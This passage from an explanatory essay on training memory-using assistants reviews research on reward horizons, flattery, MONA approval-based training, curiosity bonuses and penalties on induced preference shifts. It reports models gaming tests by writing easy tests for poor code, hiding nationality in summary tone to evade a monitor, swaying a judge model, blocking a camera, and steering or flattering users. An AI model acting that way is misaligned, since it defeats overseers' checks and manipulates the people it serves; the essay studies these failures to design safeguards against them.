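Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and for the first two kinds of failure, they counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The results therefore don't show how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. The models were current around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. But memory did contribute to the failures. Swapping the lists between cases cut the first kind by a factor of 2 to 12, and removing the memories substantially reduced the second.

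Filtering memories before the model sees them reduces these harms but also removes much of the benefit. A strict filter that kept only memories worded much like the question cut the first failure rate from 50% to 0% and the flattery rate from 88% to 14%, but failures to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%. A language model acting as the filter cut the first rate only to 31% and left flattery almost unchanged.

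Memories also go out of date. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) treats stored preferences as an estimate of the user's true preferences, which may shift at any time, and has the agent revise that estimate from the user's feedback. The director's assistant needs a similar way to update its memory if she stops wanting the figures first.

Ending the horizon at the session prevents none of this, because the harm occurs within a single conversation. A session-length reward can penalise the use of irrelevant memories if it annoys the user straight away. Flattery is more dangerous, since the assistant can infer from a stored belief what the user would like to hear. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to identify susceptible users from hints in one conversation, and memory could supply such hints from every earlier one.

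### How much of the gain needs a longer horizon?

Two further tests by Mehri and colleagues help to estimate how much a model could still gain from learning about users better. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 62.3% of the problems on average when the simulated users had no preferences, and 41.8% when they did. Telling the model each user's preferences at the start raised the lower figure to 46.3%, practically the same as the 46.4% it reached by taking notes.

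For this model, then, better knowledge of stated preferences would barely raise the success rate. The remaining 16 points come from the difficulty of satisfying a fussy user while solving the problem. That difficulty arises during the session, so a reward that ends with the session can train the model to overcome it.

There is slightly more room to reduce the user's effort. Users corrected the model 2.98 times per session without memory, 1.96 times with notes and 1.61 times when it knew their preferences from the start. Notes therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible reduction. The remaining third of a correction per session includes the early sessions, when the notes were still nearly empty, and no reward could remove all of that. (Full knowledge isn't a strict upper limit, because the notes also recorded how to satisfy a preference and sometimes did better.)

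On this evidence, the measured loss from ending the horizon at the session is close to zero for recording preferences that users state themselves. That figure shouldn't be extended to the rest of the director's list, because none of these experiments compared an assistant trained on how later sessions with a user went with one trained only up to the end of each session. None measured whether an assistant leaves work in a state that its user can resume, or teaches her a useful convention. The loss is probably largest where the assistant has to take up her time first, as when it asks about a preference she hasn't mentioned, because a session-length reward counts all of that time against the assistant and an instruction to take good notes doesn't make up for it.

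## Can help across sessions be trained without rewarding preference change?

If asking the director about a lasting preference and steering her taste produce their benefits at the same time, any horizon rewards both or neither. To reward only the question, training needs other information, such as an evaluator's opinion of the assistant's actions or an estimate of what the director would have wanted without its influence. Several designs supply such information, and some work well in simulations. However, they rely on facts about the user that a developer can specify in a simulation but only estimate for a real person.

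### Approving a step before its results arrive

Suppose that on Monday the assistant asks the director whether she always wants the figures before the text, and stores her answer. An evaluator can read the note that day and estimate how useful it will be. If that estimate counts towards Monday's reward, training can encourage such questions without using any reward from later sessions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop a general method of this kind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward, $v$. MONA replaces the later reward with an overseer's approval:

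$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[v(s_{t+1})\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The estimate is about the future, but it must not depend on the action's actual consequences. The assistant can still learn a long plan, as long as the overseer recognises in advance that each step is useful.

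Farquhar and colleagues prove that a learner trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the present approval, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is.

In the earlier example, asking the question lowered reward by 1 in the current session and raised it by 0.5 in each later one. If the evaluator expects the note to help in three later sessions, it might give an approval of 1.5, so asking has a net reward of +0.5. If it recognises steering and gives no approval, steering has a net reward of −1. This depends entirely on the evaluator's judgement, because steering that looked like sound advice on style could also receive 1.5.

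A variant counts actual rewards for the next few steps and uses approval only for what follows. An assistant could then get full credit for everything up to the end of the task, plus approval for the notes and open points it leaves behind. Farquhar and colleagues warn that with a moving window, rewards beyond the window can still affect the learner indirectly, because they influence the actions it will take within the window. Episodes that end with the task avoid this problem.

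### How MONA performed

The experiments used three settings in which a learner could earn more by misbehaving over several steps. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for how thoroughly they checked the code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let the code's score affect how the model wrote its tests.

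In the second setting, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched nationality every time, and matched whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

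The third setting was a small grid in which an agent could block a camera to score twice. Agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to do this. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task properly, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

Another loan experiment set the approval for a summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and scoring the result. The model soon learned to sway the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected decisions again. The same problem could arise with memory if a developer scored the director's notes by how well a later assistant pleased her with them. A note that she responds well to praise might earn a high score.

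Forecasts of the user's later ratings are also unsuitable as approval, because they would reward the assistant for successfully steering her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about prediction markets, where traders might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high reward. The evaluator should instead judge whether a note accurately records what the user said and helps with what she wants now. Mehri and colleagues' reward for notes already did much of this for preferences users stated.

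An assistant trained with MONA won't learn a useful habit if the overseer can't see its value in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery that earns reward in a single reply. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still limited and monitoring was enough. They developed it for much more capable systems, and none of their experiments involved users whose preferences could change.

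They also consider foresight safer than the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues used against false reassurance. Trainers of an assistant could use hindsight to judge the outcome of the current task, and foresight-based approval to judge whatever the assistant leaves for later tasks. The assistant could still misbehave over several steps within the current task.

### Can an evaluator tell when memory helps?

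The approval is useful only if the evaluator knows what users want from the assistant's memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people, who built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and then compared pairs of replies to their own past questions, with one reply in each pair using their memories.

When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When it was encouraged to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory changed the reply substantially, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

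Automatic evaluators favoured replies with memory much more than people did. In 291 pairs where participants had strong preferences, the participants chose the reply with memory 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.2 and 81.1% for an existing reward model that could see the memories. Training on either evaluator could teach an assistant to bring up personal details when users would rather it didn't.

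The paper's own reward model learns from the participants' choices. A language model proposes criteria that might explain them, such as whether a reply assumes too much about the user, and then an evaluator compares the two replies on each criterion. With $x$ for these comparisons and $w$ for their learned weights, the predicted probability that someone prefers the reply with memory is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w \cdot x)}}$$

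where $b$ is a constant. This model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people outside its training data, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 judging directly and 55.0% for always choosing the reply without memory. People were not perfectly consistent either. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, 73.9% of their strong preferences still favoured the same reply.

The score's two largest weights were for headings and length, so an assistant trained on it might learn to write longer replies with more headings. Removing the criteria about memory lowered accuracy to 67.0%, so those criteria add something beyond presentation.

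This reward model scores finished replies, but approving a note requires a score on the day the assistant writes it. The researchers haven't yet used the model to train an assistant. It could help teach restraint within a session, though it measures what people like now, including any tastes they have acquired from an assistant.

### Rewarding a better understanding of the user

An assistant can also earn reward directly for what it finds out. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a simulated teacher whose students had one of two learning styles. After each turn, a separate language model read the conversation and estimated the probability $p_t$ that the student had their true style. The simplest successful version gave the teacher a bonus equal to the increase in this probability. Over a conversation of $T$ turns, the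 bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(p_{t+1} - p_t\right) = p_T - p_0$$

If the estimated probability starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9, the total reward is 0.4, whether the conversation takes two turns or ten. A version that rewarded the probability itself at every turn led the teacher to prolong conversations.

A bonus like this can make a question about a lasting preference worthwhile even if the horizon ends with the session. If the question lowers reward by 1 and raises the probability by 0.4, it pays once the bonus has a weight above 2.5. (Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. That result concerns endless conversations with discounting, where the final term shrinks to nothing. When a session ends, the final term remains.)

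Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, rated the teacher with the bonus as more personalised than an ordinarily trained one in 75.25% of comparisons, but preferred its conversation quality in only 40.25%. A version that used the logarithm of the probability won 74% of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5% on quality. Wan and colleagues also designed a harder task, recommending exercise to people with 20 attributes, but tested it only with a scripted adviser.

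One variant rewarded the teacher for being certain about the student's style, even if it was wrong. This produced what Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". In one conversation, the student asked for stories but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities, apparently because this made the student look like a clear case of one type.

This matters because developers have no record of a real user's true type. They might be tempted to reward the assistant for being certain about a user instead, which it can achieve by making her more predictable. Asking the director to confirm each conclusion would be a partial check, but she might also confirm a taste the assistant had given her.

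### Simulated users who cannot change

Approval and curiosity bonuses avoid counting later sessions. A developer could instead count all of them, using simulated users whose preferences stay the same. A profile of each simulated user, written before the first session, would determine the score in every later one. Over 20 sessions, asking about a preference would earn $-1 + 0.5 \times 19 = 8.5$, while steering would lose at least 1 and gain nothing.

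Parts of this design already exist. Wan and colleagues kept each student's learning style fixed for one conversation, and Mehri and colleagues gave each simulated user three preferences that stayed fixed across sessions. Neither team used the results of later sessions as the reward.

A language model playing the user may not stick to its written profile, because it reads everything the assistant writes and its replies can change as a result. One of UserRL's environments relies on this by rewarding the assistant for changing the simulated user's opinion. If a simulated director starts to praise the assistant's easy style in her tenth session, and her praise is the reward, training still rewards the assistant for steering her preferences, despite her written profile.

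It is therefore safer to have a separate program or model score the work against the original profile. A simulated user whose preferences had drifted could still affect the reward indirectly, for example by making fewer corrections, which would shorten the session. To check for drift, a developer could run sessions with both the trained assistant and a neutral one, and give the simulated user the same questionnaire after each session.

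Behaviour that was harmless in training might also affect real people differently. The assistant was never penalised for changing anyone's preferences, because preferences were treated as fixed in the scoring. For example, it may have learned to offer the same layout every time, which has no effect on a profile but could gradually narrow a real person's taste.

An assistant trained only with users whose preferences never change may also treat a change of mind as a mistake and keep relying on an old note. Developers could address this by changing some profiles on a schedule set in advance. The assistant would learn to notice changes but would gain nothing by trying to cause them.

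### Scoring later sessions by earlier preferences

With real users, a developer could approximate a fixed profile by recording someone's preferences at the start and scoring every later session by them. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, this is the initial reward:

$$U_{\mathrm{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Every term uses the original cognitive state $\theta_0$, so an assistant can't raise the total by making a user easier to please. It can still gain by controlling how her preferences develop.

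Scoring an assistant by a user's initial preferences can cause lock-in, where the assistant holds someone to preferences they might have outgrown. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences. The highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returns to his ordinary views, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him again, even though he now objects. A therapy chatbot scored the same way may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that a client would otherwise have come to question.

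The opposite can also happen, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an assistant could motivate him to do so. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and rates it at −10 per step, but the initial reward still favours keeping him a poet. The assistant has changed his preferences to satisfy the old ones and left him permanently dissatisfied.

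For the charity director, the risk depends on how long the developer keeps scoring by her old preferences. If she comes to like charts much more over the next year, the score would still reflect her current taste. Her taste would rarely change enough in a week to matter. Her preferences about reports are also little evidence of how she would want a grant application written, so the developer would have to extrapolate.

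But earlier preferences sometimes deserve priority. In another example from the same paper, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. If the assistant always followed her latest wish, her first request would be pointless.

### Ignoring gains that come through changed tastes

A developer could also score later sessions by the preferences the user would have had without the assistant's influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into two parts. The "delicate" part, which may include a person's political beliefs, is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. The "robust" part is everything else. An action earns reward for its effects through the robust part, but not for those through the delicate part.

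To calculate this reward, the developer simulates what follows an action $a$, but gives the delicate state $Z$ the values it would have had after a default action $\bar a$. In simplified notation:

$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{total reward} \mid a,\ Z = Z_{\bar a}\,\right]$$

In the director's case, the drafts and notes could be treated as robust and her taste as delicate. A note about putting the figures first still helps if her taste is what it would have been anyway, so asking keeps its later gains. Steering loses its gains because the simulation restores her unsteered taste. This method can therefore separate the two behaviours even when their losses and gains arrive at the same times.

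A toy experiment shows how the path-specific agent responds to changes it didn't intend. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent evaluates the short route as though the person would still be there after a push, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short route. Similarly, an assistant could adapt to a user's new taste without having an incentive to create it.

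The method needs a baseline for the delicate state. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the state normally develops, or freezing the state at its current value. Freezing is simplest, but it suits only preferences that would have changed little anyway.

They tested all three in the toy news recommender by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, so the recommender could still gain by serving people well enough that they came back. Every baseline slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, as they do in this simulation even with random recommendations. Removing an incentive is enough only when side effects are unlikely to do harm, a property the paper calls stability.

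Measurement is a bigger problem. No experiment can show how the director would respond to a steered assistant's later work if she had kept her unsteered taste, because she can't be in both conditions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. A simulator can supply those assumptions, but the result then depends on the simulator.

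The developer also has to decide what counts as delicate. If the assistant teaches the director to put a question mark beside every unchecked figure, it changes her habits. Training would not reward that teaching if the developer treated habits as delicate, but if the developer treated them as robust, training would also reward any other change of habit that made her easier to serve.

### Penalising changes in preferences

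Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, leave the reward for satisfying changed preferences in place and counterbalance it. They first train a model on users' past choices to estimate their preferences and predict how a new recommender would change them. They then score the items that users choose in three ways:

$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r(u_t^{\text{nat}})$$

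The first term uses the preferences $u_t$ that users have at the time. The second uses their initial preferences, $u_0$. The third uses their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed with random recommendations. The constants $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ weight the last two terms, which are the safeguards, and both were 1 in the experiments. A recommender that changes users' tastes may score well on the first term but will usually score worse on the other two.

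These are the average totals when the recommenders trained directly with the simulated users:

| Preferences used for scoring | One-step horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

In this simulation, shortening the horizon reduced the problem, but penalising the long-horizon system worked much better on both safeguard measures. The penalty lowered engagement by about 30%, where engagement is the score by current preferences.

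A real developer would have to train and test with estimated preferences. When the researchers trained on their learned model of users, the penalised system did almost as well with the true simulated users, with a total of 15.52 across the three scores compared with 16.05. The learned model was less reliable for detecting harm. It still ranked the penalised system higher, but it put the harmful, unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36.

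The simulated users were simple, and Carroll and colleagues chose the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change those users. Their baseline is hard to transfer to an assistant, since random replies would be useless. A comparison group with delayed access would show only what people wanted on average, not what this director would have wanted.

The penalty also applies to welcome changes, such as learning to write more clearly. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to allow such changes with a rule that accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. The rule is often too strict. In the examples of Bob and of Diana on her couch, only doing nothing passes.

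### A project the user declares

The user could supply some of the missing information. Suppose the director opens a project called "Annual report", writes a short brief about what her trustees need, and works on it over several sessions. The assistant keeps its notes in the project, where she can read, correct and delete them. When she closes the project, an evaluator scores the finished report against the brief, and the score counts towards the reward for every session in the project. The assistant can then earn reward for the note about legacies and the list of open points through the report they helped to produce.

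The assistant could still increase its reward by steering the director's preferences during a long project, since steering became worthwhile at four sessions in the earlier example. Scoring the report against the brief reduces this risk because the result depends less on her taste at the end. This still scores by earlier preferences, but any lock-in ends with the project, and she can revise the brief if her aims change. The assistant might gain by talking her into an easier brief, so the evaluator would need to check any revision the assistant suggested.

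The reward for the project doesn't cover what the assistant carries into the next one. For that, the assistant could propose a few notes to keep, such as "wants the figures before the text". An evaluator would approve each note if the conversations supported it, and the director could edit or reject it. Her corrections would also provide training data on which of the assistant's conclusions were wrong.

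Editable memory makes what the assistant has learned easier to check, but it doesn't reveal every influence on the user. Her taste can change without any note recording it. If the assistant has led her to prefer its easy style, she may sincerely approve a note recording that preference. Many users won't check their notes. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could edit their profiles before submitting them, but the study didn't test whether editing made the memories more useful. None of the experiments above based rewards on a project the user had declared, so the case for this design rests on argument.

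### How the designs compare

"Measured today" in this table means that a developer could compute the reward for real users with existing methods.

| Design | Rewards learning a preference? | Avoids rewarding a change in it? | Can be measured today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of notes and plans (MONA) | Yes, if the evaluator sees their value | Yes, if the evaluator recognises steering and ignores later ratings | Yes for notes on stated preferences; less reliably for questions and plans |
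| Memory-aware reward model | Only indirectly, through replies that use memory well | Not entirely, because raters' tastes may already have changed | Yes, with 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences |
| Curiosity reward | Yes, within the conversation | Yes, if a fixed true answer exists; no, if it rewards certainty | Only with simulated users |
| Simulated users with fixed preferences | Yes, across sessions | Yes, if the score comes from the original profile | Only in simulation |
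| Scoring by initial preferences | Yes, for preferences the user already had | No; it can reward lock-in or, as with Derek, a change | Partly, because old preferences may not cover new tasks |
| Path-specific objective | Yes | Yes, though side effects remain | Only in simulation |
| Penalty on preference shifts | Yes | Partly, depending on its weight and baseline | Only as an estimate, so far tested with simulated users |
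| Declared project with editable memory | Yes within the project; afterwards only with approval | Not reliably in a long project | Yes for work with a finished product; no for companionship or open-ended coaching |
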